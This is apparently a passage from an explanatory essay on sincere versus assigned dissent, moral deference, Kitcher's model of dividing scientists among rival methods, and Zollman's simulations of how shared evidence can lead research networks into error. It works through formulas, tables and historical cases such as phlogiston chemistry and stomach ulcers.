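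Each participant thought she was reading messages from the other three, but the experimenters had written them all in advance. Two of the three always agreed with her. Depending on the condition, the third also agreed, argued sincerely for a high sum, or argued for a high sum because the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate. The arguments for the high sum were the same in both cases.

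Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter generally had the most thoughts of their own, rather than paraphrases of what they had read, and gave balanced attention to both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate had more thoughts in favour of their original position. Nemeth concluded that they had been convincing themselves they were right all along.

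Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then tried to make the devil's advocate more effective. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and an accomplice of the experimenters typed the same dissenting comments in every version. In one version she was presented as a sincere dissenter. In the other three the experimenter had asked her to play devil's advocate, and the participants either did not know her real opinion, knew that she disagreed with what she was arguing, or knew that she agreed with it. The participants then wrote as many solutions as they could. Those who heard the sincere dissenter produced more solutions, and more creative ones, than those who heard any of the devil's advocates. What they knew about the advocate's real opinion made no difference.

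This supports Mill only in part. One of the advocates believed what she was arguing, and everyone knew it, but she had no more effect than the others. Nemeth argues that people respond to someone with the courage to disagree unprompted, because such a person makes them wonder whether they are wrong. They respond differently to someone who is playing a part, since they cannot hope to change her mind. Nemeth's account gives no figures for the size of these effects. Neither task had a correct answer, so the results do not show that sincere dissent brought anyone closer to the truth.

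Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, compared real disagreement with the use of a devil's advocate in three-person groups formed from 201 employees and managers. In some groups all three members already favoured the same option, and in others they were divided. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate. Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already prefer, and real disagreement reduced this tendency more than a devil's advocate did.

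In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues asked 135 groups of three to choose the best of four job candidates. The task had a correct answer, but each member received only part of the information. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong preference hardly ever found the best candidate. Groups that began divided did better, even when no member had started with the right choice.

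Other studies have found that a devil's advocate helps. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite a review by Charles Schwenk, who found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who were not. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, report that the technique also improved group performance compared with relying on experts without any conflict. These studies compare a devil's advocate with no dissent, so a real dissenter could still be more effective. O'Connor and Nemeth (2019), in *Better Than Individuals?*, rate role-playing as less effective than authentic dissent.

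Real disagreement and an assigned devil's advocate may also work best together. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, found that groups with both were less inclined to keep putting money into a failing choice. Perhaps the assigned role made it easier for the real dissenters to get a hearing.

Real dissent can also do harm. De Dreu and Weingart pooled studies of working teams and found that teams with more disagreement about their tasks tended to perform worse. Poor performance may have caused the disagreement, but people are likely to quarrel more bitterly about morality than about a job candidate.

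Mill was probably right that an earnest opponent has an effect that an assigned one lacks. These experiments concerned juries' awards, business problems and the like, so they did not test his larger claim that people understand a true moral belief better after someone has attacked it. For groups that have no dissenter, Nemeth suggests in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that the members write at length against their own decision, which is close to the exercise Mill recommended.

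### Taking someone's word about right and wrong

Eleanor has always enjoyed eating meat, but she realizes that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a friend she knows to be reliable. The friend tells her that eating meat is wrong, and Eleanor believes it. Even if the friend is right, many people feel that something is missing, though they would not mind if Eleanor had taken her friend's word about the time of a train.

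In "The Puzzle of Pure Moral Deference" (2009), the philosopher Sarah McGrath asked why it seems odd to defer to a friend on a moral question itself. She set aside cases in which the friend knows more facts, such as how farmers treat their animals. If moral claims are true or false in the way that other claims are, some people should be better judges of them, and it should be sensible to take their word. McGrath therefore saw a difficulty for moral realism, the view that there are moral facts that do not depend on what anybody thinks.

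Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, surveys several possible explanations, including that there is no moral knowledge for the friend to pass on and that trusting other people about morality damages one's character. In the 2009 article that Eleanor comes from, Hills argues that Eleanor lacks moral understanding. Someone who understands why eating meat is wrong can explain it in her own words and work out what to think about a new case. Eleanor cannot say whether it is wrong to eat oysters, because she does not know whether her friend was thinking of animal suffering, climate damage or something else. She also cannot give up meat for the reasons that make eating it wrong. Hills therefore thinks people have strong reasons to work out moral questions for themselves. She describes a virtuous person as "her own moral compass", a phrase that *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass* takes up.

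Eleanor's belief is much like Mill's dead dogma, and just as fragile. Landes and colleagues point out that what people learn by deference depends on the person they learned it from. If Eleanor finds out that her friend is a fraud, she loses her only reason to think that eating meat is wrong.

Philosophers disagree about whether understanding is more than knowledge. In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, Paulina Sliwa argues that moral understanding is just the ability to know right from wrong, and that Hills's account leaves out what people learn from experiencing something themselves. Mill's remark about proverbs supports her view. In *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, Boyd argues that conversation can give people moral understanding when the speaker and listener cooperate. If Eleanor had kept asking her friend why, she might have learned the reasons as well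 as the verdict. The friend might even have told her the best objections, and then she could have learned much of what Mill wanted without meeting an opponent.

David Enoch, in "A Defense of Moral Deference" (2014), argues that people sometimes ought to defer to others' moral judgment. Suppose that a man must vote on whether his country will go to war, and that a friend has judged such questions better than he has. If he follows his own judgment, he knowingly takes a greater risk of helping to kill people unjustly. He could hardly justify this to the victims by saying that he had wanted to understand the matter for himself. Enoch accepts that moral understanding is valuable, but not that it is worth the extra risk to other people. Richard Chappell's blog post *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) argues that ignoring reliable testimony does not produce understanding anyway. If Eleanor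 ignored her friend's testimony that eating meat is wrong, she would keep eating meat and still not understand the question.

A person can often follow a friend's advice today and keep asking about the reasons. Enoch has the better case when a decision cannot wait and a mistake would harm other people. But some decisions may need more than a correct verdict. Callard, in *The Devil's Advocate's Advocate*, argues that when a group punishes a wrongdoer or venerates a saint, it should act from an understanding that it can wholeheartedly avow. She defends devil's advocates because they protect this kind of deliberation.

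Enoch's argument affects only part of Mill's case. Mill warns that unexamined beliefs collapse at the first objection, and his reply about experts is that the public cannot safely trust them unless critics are free to show that they are wrong. Both points are about keeping the truth, and for that purpose it might be enough for some people to hear the dissenters and answer them. Mill's complaint that people do not know the grounds of their own opinions is about understanding, which nobody can acquire for someone else. The fading of meaning involves both truth and understanding, because a Christian who repeats a maxim with no idea what it requires no longer understands it or believes the truth that the words once expressed to him.

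Practice in answering objections does not make a belief true, however. In *Cannibals All!* (1857), the Virginian writer George Fitzhugh defended slavery by arguing that slaves in the South lived better than free workers in the North. Abolitionists had been attacking slavery for decades and he knew their arguments well, so he did not hold his false belief as a dead dogma.

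## When should a community want some members to pursue the less likely view?

Mill left open how many opponents an accepted opinion needs, and whether it could have too many. Kitcher took up a similar question about scientists, asking when it is bad for chemistry that every chemist works on the same theory, and what might prevent that.

### The chemists who changed sides at noon

In 1774 nearly every chemist in Europe accepted the phlogiston theory of burning. By 1804 they had abandoned it for the "new chemistry" of Antoine Lavoisier, who explained burning by oxygen. Kitcher imagines that just before noon on 23 April 1787, the evidence supports the phlogiston theory to degree 0.51 and the new chemistry to degree 0.49. At noon Lavoisier performs an important experiment that reverses the two figures. Once the news has spread, every rational chemist switches to the new chemistry.

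The evidence has shifted by only 0.02, but the whole community has switched from one view to the other. If the experiment was misleading, nobody is still working on the theory it wrongly discredited.

Kitcher asks what a "philosopher-monarch" would think of this. The monarch directs all research, can judge exactly how good each theory is, and wants the community to reach the truth in the end. With the evidence so evenly balanced, the monarch would prefer some chemists to be slower to see which theory was better. Kitcher uses the monarch only to ask how scientists would divide their work if they cared most about what the whole community, including later generations, comes to know. The community optimum is the division that gives the community the best chance of reaching its goal. Kitcher's problem is that people who each follow the evidence may not divide their work that way.

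Kitcher gives two historical examples. Joseph Priestley defended phlogiston long after most chemists had given it up. Kitcher accepts that this was probably unreasonable, and chemists never returned to the theory. In the 1920s and 1930s, the geologist Alexander du Toit kept working on Alfred Wegener's theory that the continents move, although geophysicists seemed to have proved that no force could move them. Geologists accepted in the 1960s that continents do move. Kitcher thinks both communities were better off for having a stubborn minority, because in each case someone thoroughly pursued the theory that seemed less likely.

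### Dividing chemists between two methods

The mathematics is easier for methods than for theories, so Kitcher begins with a story about methods. Chemists want to know the structure of a very important molecule. They can take X-ray photographs and use them to rule out possible structures, or they can guess and build models out of something like a toy construction kit. Everybody agrees that a chemist working alone would have a better chance with X-rays. The chemists are all rational, so they all use X-rays, and "They are still working on the problem," which only model building could have solved.

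In the model, each method has an upper limit on its chance of success, however many people use it. Call the limit p₁ for X-rays and p₂ for model building. If n chemists use X-rays, the chance that X-rays give the answer is

p₁(1 − e^(−kn))

where k measures how quickly extra people improve the chance. The chance is zero when nobody uses the method, rises fast with the first few people, and then levels off just below p₁. If the community has N chemists, the other N − n build models, and their chance follows the same kind of curve. Kitcher assumes for simplicity that the two methods cannot both work, so the community's chance of success is the sum:

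p₁(1 − e^(−kn)) + p₂(1 − e^(−k(N − n)))

At the best split, one more person would add as much to either method, since otherwise it would pay to move somebody. This means that p₁e^(−kn) = p₂e^(−k(N − n)). Taking logarithms and solving for n gives

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

The community should divide whenever ln p₁ − ln p₂ is less than kN. So division is best when there are many chemists, when a few people can make good progress with a method, or when the two methods are similarly promising.

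As an invented example, suppose there are 100 chemists, k is 0.1, p₁ is 0.5 and p₂ is 0.3. Then ln p₁ − ln p₂ is about 0.51, far below kN = 10. The formula gives n = 52.6, so the best split is 53 chemists on X-rays and 47 on models.

| Chemists on X-rays / models | Chance from X-rays | Chance from models | Community's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 90 / 10 | 0.500 | 0.190 | 0.690 |
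| 63 / 37 | 0.499 | 0.293 | 0.792 |
| 53 / 47 | 0.498 | 0.297 | 0.795 |

No split can do better than 0.8, because there is a 0.2 chance that neither method would ever work. Moving 47 people away from X-rays does little harm, since the remaining 53 are nearly as likely to succeed as all 100 would be. The gain would be smaller if both methods might succeed. If their successes were independent, the 53/47 split would give about 0.647, still much better than 0.5.

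A small community should not divide. With only five chemists and the same methods, kN is 0.5, just under 0.51, so all five should use X-rays. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, relates this to an older dispute between Thomas Kuhn and Imre Lakatos. Kuhn, a historian of science, thought that a mature science makes progress when its members share one framework. Lakatos, a philosopher, thought it needed competing research programmes at all times. On Kitcher's formula, Kuhn is right about communities too small to make full use of their best method, and Lakatos is often right about larger ones.

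### Rivals for a prize

Suppose 99 of the 100 chemists already use X-rays, and the last one wants to use whichever method is more likely to produce the answer. X-rays have a chance of 0.5, while models built by one person have a chance of less than 0.03, so she chooses X-rays. Her choice improves the community's chance of finding the answer by about two in a million, whereas building models would have improved it by nearly three in a hundred.

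Kitcher objects to the reply that a truly rational chemist would consider the community's chance of success and build models. He thinks this solves the problem by redefining rationality, and that it hides how much altruism the new definition requires. He tries the opposite assumption, that the chemists care only about winning a famous prize for the discovery. Chemists can then win only if their method works, and everyone who used that method has the same chance of winning, so each chemist who joins a method lowers the chances of the others using it.

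When all 100 chemists use X-rays, each has a chance of 0.5 divided by 100, or 0.005. One who starts building models has a chance of about 0.029, nearly six times as good. Others will follow her until changing methods no longer pays. Once both methods have plenty of people, their chances are close to p₁ and p₂, and the two kinds of ticket are equally valuable when p₁/n equals p₂/(N − n). This gives

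n = p₁N / (p₁ + p₂)

In the example n is 62.5, and 63/37 is the only split in which nobody has a reason to switch. The community's chance is then 0.792, just below the monarch's 0.795.

The prize divides the chemists because it gives each of them a selfish reason to avoid a crowd. It does not divide them perfectly, because a newcomer to a crowded method mostly takes her chance of winning from colleagues already using it. The sixty-third chemist on X-rays has a chance of about 0.008 of winning, but she raises the chance that X-rays will work by only 0.0001. Kitcher thinks that perseverance, national loyalty and political commitment may also spread scientists out. It is less clear whether moral dissenters compete for anything like a prize.

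### How a community gets stuck

A method may be nearly useless until enough people work on it. Kitcher represents this with an S-shaped curve, on which the chance of success rises slowly at first, then fast, and reaches its limit when a fraction k of the community is using the method. If k is less than a half, the community has enough people to bring both methods to their limits, and should do so. If k is between a half and 1, the community should still divide, although it cannot bring both to their limits. If k is 1 or more, everyone should use the better method.

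Prize-seekers may fail to divide even when they should. Suppose the same 100 chemists face the same limits of 0.5 and 0.3, but each method now needs 20 people to reach its limit. A split of 63/37 would be ideal, and once the chemists had reached it, nobody would want to switch methods. But if they all start on X-rays, the first to leave has only about a 0.002 chance of winning the prize, compared with 0.005 if she stays. So nobody leaves, and the community's chance of success remains at 0.5.

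Kitcher concludes that large communities are especially likely to get stuck. This follows from his curve, which makes the number of people a method needs grow in proportion to the community. People stay with the current method because too many others would have to leave with them. If models always needed 20 people, a larger community would get stuck less easily. With 500 chemists all using X-rays, each would have a chance of only 0.001, so even one working alone on models would be better off.

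Kitcher's remedy is for several people to switch methods together. If the head of a laboratory changes methods, her graduate students may have to change too. In the example, a group of three is enough, because each member would then have a chance of about 0.006, and others would soon want to join them. Kitcher's uncomfortable conclusion is that a little local autocracy can make science more flexible.

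Some of Mill's experiments in living also need a group. In the 1820s, several hundred people tried common ownership of property at New Harmony, Robert Owen's settlement in Indiana, which one family could not have done alone.

### When to act and when to keep options open

The phlogiston story was about theories, and choosing a theory is more complicated than choosing a method because a true theory may still fail to overcome its difficulties. In Kitcher's simplified version, exactly one of two theories is true. Their probabilities, q₁ and q₂, add up to 1, and q₁ is slightly larger.

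If everyone works on the more probable theory and it is true, the community gains u₁. If it is false, their effort is wasted, which Kitcher counts as a loss of the same size. The expected value of everyone working on that theory is therefore (q₁ − q₂)u₁.

If the community divides, and gives both theories enough people for a fair trial, the true one overcomes its difficulties with probability p. Kitcher assumes that the false one never does. Success settles the dispute and is worth u₂, which is less than u₁. If the true theory fails to overcome its difficulties, the dispute stays where it was, which is worth 0. Whichever theory is true, somebody is working on it, so q₁ and q₂ drop out and the expected value is p·u₂. The community should divide when

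p·u₂ > (q₁ − q₂)·u₁

Acting now on the more probable theory is better when the evidence already strongly favours it, or when further work is unlikely to settle the matter even if people work hard on the right theory. It is also better when full commitment to the truth now is worth much more than settling the dispute later.

In the phlogiston story, q₁ − q₂ is only 0.02. If a true theory has an even chance of overcoming its difficulties, and settling the dispute is worth half as much as having backed the right theory from the start, then dividing the community is worth 0.25u₁ and unanimity is worth 0.02u₁. On these invented figures, the community should keep dividing its members until one theory has a probability above 0.625.

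Selfish motives could also produce this division. If each scientist wants to be remembered as an early champion of the winning theory, the stable split puts a share q₁ of the community on the more probable theory, which in the story would be 51 chemists in every hundred.

The result depends heavily on how bad a unanimous mistake is. If it merely wasted time and counted as 0 instead of −u₁, unanimity in the example would be worth 0.51u₁, and the chemists would do better to stay together. Kitcher allows the value of a mistake to vary. In moral matters a unanimous mistake can be terrible, which favours dividing. But Kitcher also assigns 0 to a divided community that has not yet settled the question. This is hard to accept when the question is how to treat people, because in a town that divides over smacking, one group of parents treats its children wrongly for as long as the trial lasts.

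Kitcher also assumes that a theory that overcomes all its difficulties is true, and admits that clever people can keep a false theory looking plausible. This danger is greater in morality, as George Fitzhugh's long defence of slavery suggests.

### What the scientists would have to know

Prize-seekers can divide themselves in this way only if they know how many others are using each method and how good the methods are. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, doubt that scientists usually know either. Kitcher had foreseen this kind of objection and replied that scientists often have a rough sense that too many people are working on something, and that his exact figures only idealise such judgments. Muldoon and Weisberg tested what happens to the division of labour when scientists know less than the model assumes.

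One simulation placed 500 scientists at random on a surface, varied how far they could see, and had them choose between an easier and a harder project. When they could all see one another, they knew exactly how many people were on each project, and the community divided itself properly, with most members on the harder one. When they could see only about half as far, most chose the easier project, and when they could see less than about a third as far, nobody chose the harder one. Scientists with limited sight saw few of their colleagues on the easier project, so they overestimated how much it needed them.

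In Zollman's simulations, by contrast, limited information preserves variety. But his inquirers lack information about one another's results, whereas these scientists cannot see what their colleagues have chosen.

Muldoon and Weisberg then let scientists disagree about how easy the projects were, while keeping their average opinion correct. This did less damage. As opinions varied more, the share of scientists on the wrong project rose from 1 to 7 per cent, and to nearly 12 per cent when one project was much easier than the other. Most of these errors put too many scientists on the easier project, though with only 50 scientists, about 17 per cent moved to the harder one instead.

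Muldoon and Weisberg's simulations reward each scientist according to how much she adds to her project's chance of success, a scheme taken from the philosopher Michael Strevens, so they do not test Kitcher's prize directly. But Kitcher's prize-seekers also need to know how many rivals they have, and would make a similar mistake if they could see only a few of them.

Disagreement among scientists may also help. Viola reports the philosopher Alvin Goldman's point that scientists who want only the truth may work on different methods simply because they disagree about which is best. In Kitcher's story, nobody built models because everybody agreed about the methods.

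Muldoon and Weisberg have a deeper objection to the probabilities themselves. A method either can find the structure of the molecule or it cannot, so they ask what a chance of 0.3 could mean. They conclude that such figures are only scientists' own bets, which will differ from one scientist to another. Kitcher's best answer, in a footnote, is that the figures measure a method's prospects given what the community knows. If chemists have used X-rays and models on hundreds of other molecules, they can compare how often each succeeded. This works for familiar methods, but not for a new theory or a way of life that nobody has tried.

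An earlier paper, Weisberg and Muldoon's *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2009), uses a model in which scientists need less knowledge. They move around a map where each point is a way of studying a topic and its height is the importance of what that approach would reveal. They know only the places that they or others have visited. "Followers" prefer places where others have found something, and "mavericks" avoid places where others have been. Ten followers never found both of the map's two peaks in 100 runs, and 200 followers found both in only 12 per cent of runs. Ten scientists who ignored one another found both peaks in 95 runs out of 100. Mavericks did far better than either group, and a few of them could lead followers to explore more.

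Other philosophers have disputed the size of the mavericks' advantage. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson argued in "Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor" (2015) that seeking out new approaches need not be the best strategy, and that some of Weisberg and Muldoon's conclusions resulted from errors. The followers' poor performance is easier to believe, since people who go only where others have succeeded will leave many approaches unexplored.

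### Whether the first should take everything

Science's actual prize system gives nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. Strevens (2003) argued in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* that this rule allocates scientists well, because repeating a discovery usually brings society little further benefit. The rule encourages some scientists to try unpromising projects but sends more of them to the project most likely to succeed.

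According to NYU's *Extra credit #1*, a question sheet for a philosophy of science course, Strevens also objected that Kitcher's prize encouraged free riding because everyone who worked on the winning programme shared it equally. For example, the sixty-third chemist on X-rays gets a share of the chance of success that is about eighty times what she adds to it. If the reward depended on what each chemist added, the 100 chemists would have no reason to leave the 53/47 split.

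Muldoon and Weisberg accept Strevens's conclusion for scientists who know everything his model requires. When scientists know less, too many of them already choose the more promising project, and the priority rule sends still more there, which might leave nobody on the other.

Romero (2017) argues that the rule also discourages scientists from repeating one another's experiments, because those who confirm a result get little credit. Kitcher's chemists can recognise a correct answer when they see it, so they don't need to repeat experiments, but real scientists often do. *What institutional reforms will make science more efficient and reliable?*, a researcher's post on Springer Nature's community site, cites growing evidence that the race to be first rewards poorer work.

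A prize system does not have to be fair to be useful. Kleinberg and Oren (2022), in *Mechanisms for (Mis)allocating Scientific Credit*, proved that giving some projects and people more credit than they deserve can lead scientists who want only credit to divide their labour in the best way. The proof does not show whether any real system is unfair in the right way.

### When rivals disagree about what counts as success

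Kitcher's chemists all want the structure of the same molecule, and would all recognise it. In *Standards and the distribution of cognitive labour*, De Langhe and Greiff (2010) argue that the competition works only because the chemists share a standard, which settles what the problem is, what counts as a solution and how much the prize is worth. They compare scientists choosing among several standards to buyers choosing between VHS and Betamax, two incompatible video recorder formats. A buyer is better off if many other people choose the same format, and a scientist gains when others join her school, because they will read her work, share her methods and think her problems important. She wants her school to grow, even though she may still compete with its members.

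In their simulation, each scientist chooses among five schools according to her own taste and each school's share of recent work. When share matters little, the schools stay about equal. When it matters enough, everyone joins one school and never leaves. If scientists grow attached to their school as they work in it, the community still becomes unanimous, but on average this takes about 390 to 520 rounds instead of 66. When share matters somewhat less than that, and older scientists die and are replaced, one school dominates for a while and then loses its position to another.

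The unanimous outcome is nearly built into the model, because De Langhe and Greiff give a school's size so much weight that no personal taste could outweigh it. Their simulated scientists also never learn that a school has got something wrong. But the simulation shows that ambition need not spread people across different schools. For example, a young politician who doubts her party's position on abortion may keep quiet because the party controls the jobs she wants. She might speak up if she looked only for an uncrowded cause, as a prize-seeking chemist would.

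### How many dissenters are enough?

These criticisms mainly weaken the claim that selfish people will divide themselves well without anyone directing them. They have less force against the claim that a community is often better off divided. Muldoon and Weisberg agree with Kitcher that scientists are often right to divide their work among rival approaches, and that self-interest can sometimes help them do it.

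The monarch also needs much less knowledge than the formula suggests. In the first worked example, assigning ten of the 100 chemists to build models would raise the community's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.69, nearly two thirds of the possible gain. Assigning ten or twenty people too many or too few to models would matter much less than assigning nobody.

In the second example, a method needs 20 people to reach its limit, so it also matters whether dissenters work together. Ten chemists building models would raise the community's chance from 0.5 to 0.65, but three would raise it only to about 0.52, and one would hardly change it. Mill's solitary dissenter might well be right, but on a question like this his work would do the others little good unless more people joined him.

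## How can sharing evidence lead a whole community into error?

Kitcher's chemists all changed sides because they had all heard about the same experiment. If the news had reached only half of them, the other half would have kept working on the phlogiston theory without any prize to tempt them. In his 2007 paper, Zollman found that a community of researchers can do better when its members know less about one another's results.

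### Four researchers give up a good treatment

Zollman begins with four medical researchers, A, B, C and D, who are choosing between an old treatment and a new one. Doctors understand the old treatment well, so more work on it may reduce its side effects but won't change anyone's estimate of how often it succeeds. Nobody knows whether the new one is better, and A, B, C and D have credences of 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66, respectively, that it is. Each works on the treatment she thinks is better, so A and B stay with the old one while C and D test the new one.

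The new treatment is in fact better, but both tests happen to go slightly against it. All four researchers agree that each result has a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. For example, the new treatment might cure 60 patients in a hundred if it is better and 40 if it is worse, and C and D might each treat one patient who does not recover.

By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising credences in the light of evidence, each of these results multiplies a researcher's odds by 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. D starts with odds of 0.66 to 0.34, about 1.94 to 1 in favour of the new treatment. Her own result lowers them to 1.29, and C's result lowers them to 0.86. Her credence is now 0.463, so the odds are against the new treatment. The third column of the table shows the same calculation for the others. The last column shows the credences they would have had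 if both tests had gone well.

| Researcher | Starting credence | After two bad results | After two good results |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.180 | 0.526 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.299 | 0.684 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.316 | 0.701 |
| D | 0.66 | 0.463 | 0.814 |

After the bad results, all four researchers put the probability that the new treatment is better below 0.5, so none of them will test it again or find out that they were unlucky. If the new treatment is better, the chance of two bad results is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, or about one in six.

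If D had not heard about C's result, her credence would have been 0.564, and she would have tested the new treatment again. (Zollman's footnote has 0.5621, but his own numbers give 0.5641. The slip does not affect the argument.) That test would have had a 0.6 chance of a good result, which would have brought her credence back to 0.66. A bad result would have made her give up on the treatment.

Two good results would also have made the researchers unanimous, since even A would then have switched to the new treatment. But if all four adopted a new treatment that was really worse, they would usually discover the mistake eventually from their patients' results. If all four return to the old treatment, they get no more evidence about the new one.

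The players in the marble game could have avoided their mistake by sharing their evidence, but these researchers go wrong because they share all of theirs. Each new player draws fresh marbles whatever the group believes, whereas the researchers' beliefs determine which tests anyone carries out.

### Evidence that comes only from trying

Statisticians call this kind of choice a bandit problem, after "one-armed bandit", an old name for a slot machine. A gambler faces two machines that pay out at different rates, and he can learn a machine's rate only by playing it. If he always plays the one that seems better, he may never discover that he was wrong about the other. Interest in such problems grew in the 1950s, when statisticians were looking for more humane ways to run medical trials. Doctors learn a great deal from a trial with two equal groups, but half the patients keep getting a treatment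 that may already look worse.

Many customs have the same structure. If every parent in a town smacks disobedient children, another year of smacking will not show how the children would have turned out without it.

A gambler with plenty of time should sometimes play the machine that looks worse, to learn about it, but Zollman's researchers always choose the option that looks best at the moment. He thinks this is fairly realistic, because scientists get promotions and grants for current successes. In a group, each member also has a reason to leave the experimenting to the others, since she will learn from what they find without risking poor results herself. If everyone thinks this way, nobody experiments. Doctors have a better reason not to experiment, because few would want to give a patient the treatment they think is worse.

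The researchers in the model also ignore what they could infer from one another's choices. If a colleague who was enthusiastic about the new treatment suddenly drops it, she has probably seen bad results, but the others learn only from the results they see.

### The royal family

Zollman took the model from *Learning from Neighbors*, by the economists Bala and Goyal (1996). They imagined infinitely many people standing in a line. Each person sees her own results and those of the neighbours on either side of her, and everyone also sees the results of the same five people, whom Bala and Goyal call the Royal Family. The old option succeeds half the time. Suppose the new one succeeds 60 per cent of the time, though as far as anyone knows it might be 40. If everyone starts with a credence between 0.5 and 0.69 that the new option is better, everyone tries it.

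Infinitely many people have now tried the new option, and anyone who could see all their results would know that it was better. But suppose that all five members of the Royal Family fail, which has a chance of 0.4⁵, or about one in a hundred. Everybody sees these five failures. Each person also sees her own result and her two neighbours', so she sees at best three successes against five failures. A surplus of two failures multiplies her odds that the new option is better by 4/9, which brings anyone who started below 0.69 under 0.5. In the second round everybody returns to the old option, and nobody ever tries the new one again.

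Bala and Goyal prove that without the Royal Family, the society is certain to settle on the better option. In any neighbourhood, the early results may be good enough that someone keeps using the new option for ever. Results in neighbourhoods that do not overlap are independent. If each neighbourhood had a one in ten chance of persisting, fifty of them would all give up only about once in 200 times, and that chance shrinks as the number of neighbourhoods grows. The people who persist produce evidence for their neighbours, who produce it for theirs, and eventually everybody does equally well. The extra information from the Royal Family can therefore make the whole society worse off.

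The Royal Family network can lead a whole community into error because everyone relies on the same five results. If those results are misleading by chance, they mislead everyone instead of only a few people, so the errors are correlated.

In *Learning in Networks*, Choi, Goyal and colleagues ran an experiment with volunteers in large networks. Each volunteer received a private clue and made a guess, then repeatedly saw her neighbours' guesses and revised her own. A network with a few very well connected people was more likely to sustain a wrong consensus than the other two networks they tried. One of the others was made up of clusters, as when people mix mostly with those like themselves, and was more likely to stay divided. The experiment resembles the marble game more than the bandit problem, because the volunteers' choices gave them no new evidence. It supports the claim that highly visible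 people can mislead a group, but it does not test whether a group will stop trying a good option.

### Cycles, wheels and complete networks

Real communities are finite, so Zollman simulated groups of about a dozen people or fewer. In a cycle, each person sees the results of two neighbours. A wheel is a cycle in which one person is also linked to everyone else. In a complete network, everyone sees everyone's results.

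Each researcher started with a random credence in the new treatment and used whichever treatment she thought better. After every round she updated on her own results and those of the researchers linked to her. The new treatment was always better. A run counted as a failure once everyone went back to the old treatment, and as a success once everyone's credence in the new one passed 0.9999.

Zollman ran the simulation 10,000 times for each network. At every size he tried, the cycle succeeded more often than the wheel, and the wheel more often than the complete network. He warns against taking the exact success rates seriously, because they depend on how much better he made the new treatment, but the order stayed the same when he changed that difference. The complete network succeeded fastest and the cycle slowest.

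The wheel has more links than the cycle and distributes them unequally. To find out which difference mattered, Zollman tested every possible network of three to six people. Density, the share of possible links that a network has, was the best predictor of failure. Of the fifteen possible links among six people, a cycle uses six and a complete network uses all of them. Networks also did worse when a person's neighbours were linked to one another. But inequality in the number of links did not correlate with success, so the wheel seems to do worse than the cycle because it has more links, not because one person has so many.

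This does not show that Bala and Goyal's Royal Family is harmless. Everyone sees the family's results, but its members see only one another's and their own neighbours'. The person at the centre of a wheel sees everybody's results, so her choices should be better informed than anyone else's. An unequal network may be more dangerous when the people everybody watches can see few results themselves.

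Zollman also compared the complete network of six people with the most reliable network of that size. When the new treatment gave disappointing results, about four times as many people changed treatment in the complete network. When only one person was still trying the new treatment, the complete network was nearly three times as likely to have nobody trying it in the next round. In the sparser network, disappointing results reached only a few people at a time, and the others kept testing the new treatment.

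Good news also spreads more slowly in such a network. The groups of six succeeded in roughly 80 to 90 per cent of runs, but their average time ranged from a few hundred rounds to well over a thousand. A small gain in reliability can therefore require much more time, during which some patients receive the worse treatment. Doctors in a fast-moving epidemic might reasonably accept a higher risk of error in exchange for speed, but doctors choosing a treatment for the next century might not.

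The simulations also leave out the cases in which the old treatment is better. In those cases, every network eventually gets the right answer, and networks differ only in how long they take. If most new ideas are worse than the ones they would replace, a community gains less from limiting information than these success rates suggest.

Zollman's account avoids a difficulty in Kitcher's, where prize-seekers work on a method that they believe is less likely to succeed. Zollman's researchers all work on the method they think is best, but they disagree about which one that is because they have seen different evidence. A dissenter among them is sincere, and she might not even know that she is in a minority.

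Mill's view that people should hear both sides is compatible with this result, because nobody in Zollman's simulations decides what the others may hear. The researchers miss some results because of whom they happen to know, but every network is connected, so news can still spread to everybody indirectly. A censor would choose which results to hide, and would probably hide the ones that contradicted him. If he cut all the links between two groups, the groups might settle on different treatments and never learn from each other.

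### Stomach ulcers

In 2010 Zollman illustrated the danger with the history of stomach ulcers. In the late nineteenth century, some doctors had suggested that excess acid caused ulcers, and others had suggested bacteria. In 1954 Palmer, a prominent American specialist, published a study of stomach samples from more than a thousand people. He found no bacteria living in any of them and concluded that earlier sightings were due to contamination. For the next twenty years few researchers took the bacterial hypothesis seriously. John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor, began treating ulcers with antibiotics in 1958, apparently with great success, but he could not publish his results and the authorities eventually fined him.

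Robin Warren saw the bacteria in a human stomach in 1979, and he and Barry Marshall later argued that the bacteria caused ulcers. Other doctors were so sceptical that Marshall drank a solution of the bacteria, became ill and cured himself with antibiotics. Warren and Marshall won a Nobel Prize in 2005. Palmer's mistake was innocent, because the stain he used does not show these bacteria well.

Zollman thinks the individual scientists behaved sensibly. Palmer's study was large and careful, and anyone who read it had good reason to work on acid instead. The trouble was that so many of them read and believed it. If it had been less widely known, more of them might have kept looking for bacteria.

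Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, checked whether this happened. They searched a medical database for English-language papers on the causes of ulcers published from 1943 to 1953, the decade before Palmer's study. Of the 162 papers they analysed, only four listed bacteria as a possible cause, and only one of these discussed the idea in any detail. The word "acid" appeared in 145. Researchers had apparently abandoned the bacterial hypothesis before Palmer published his study.

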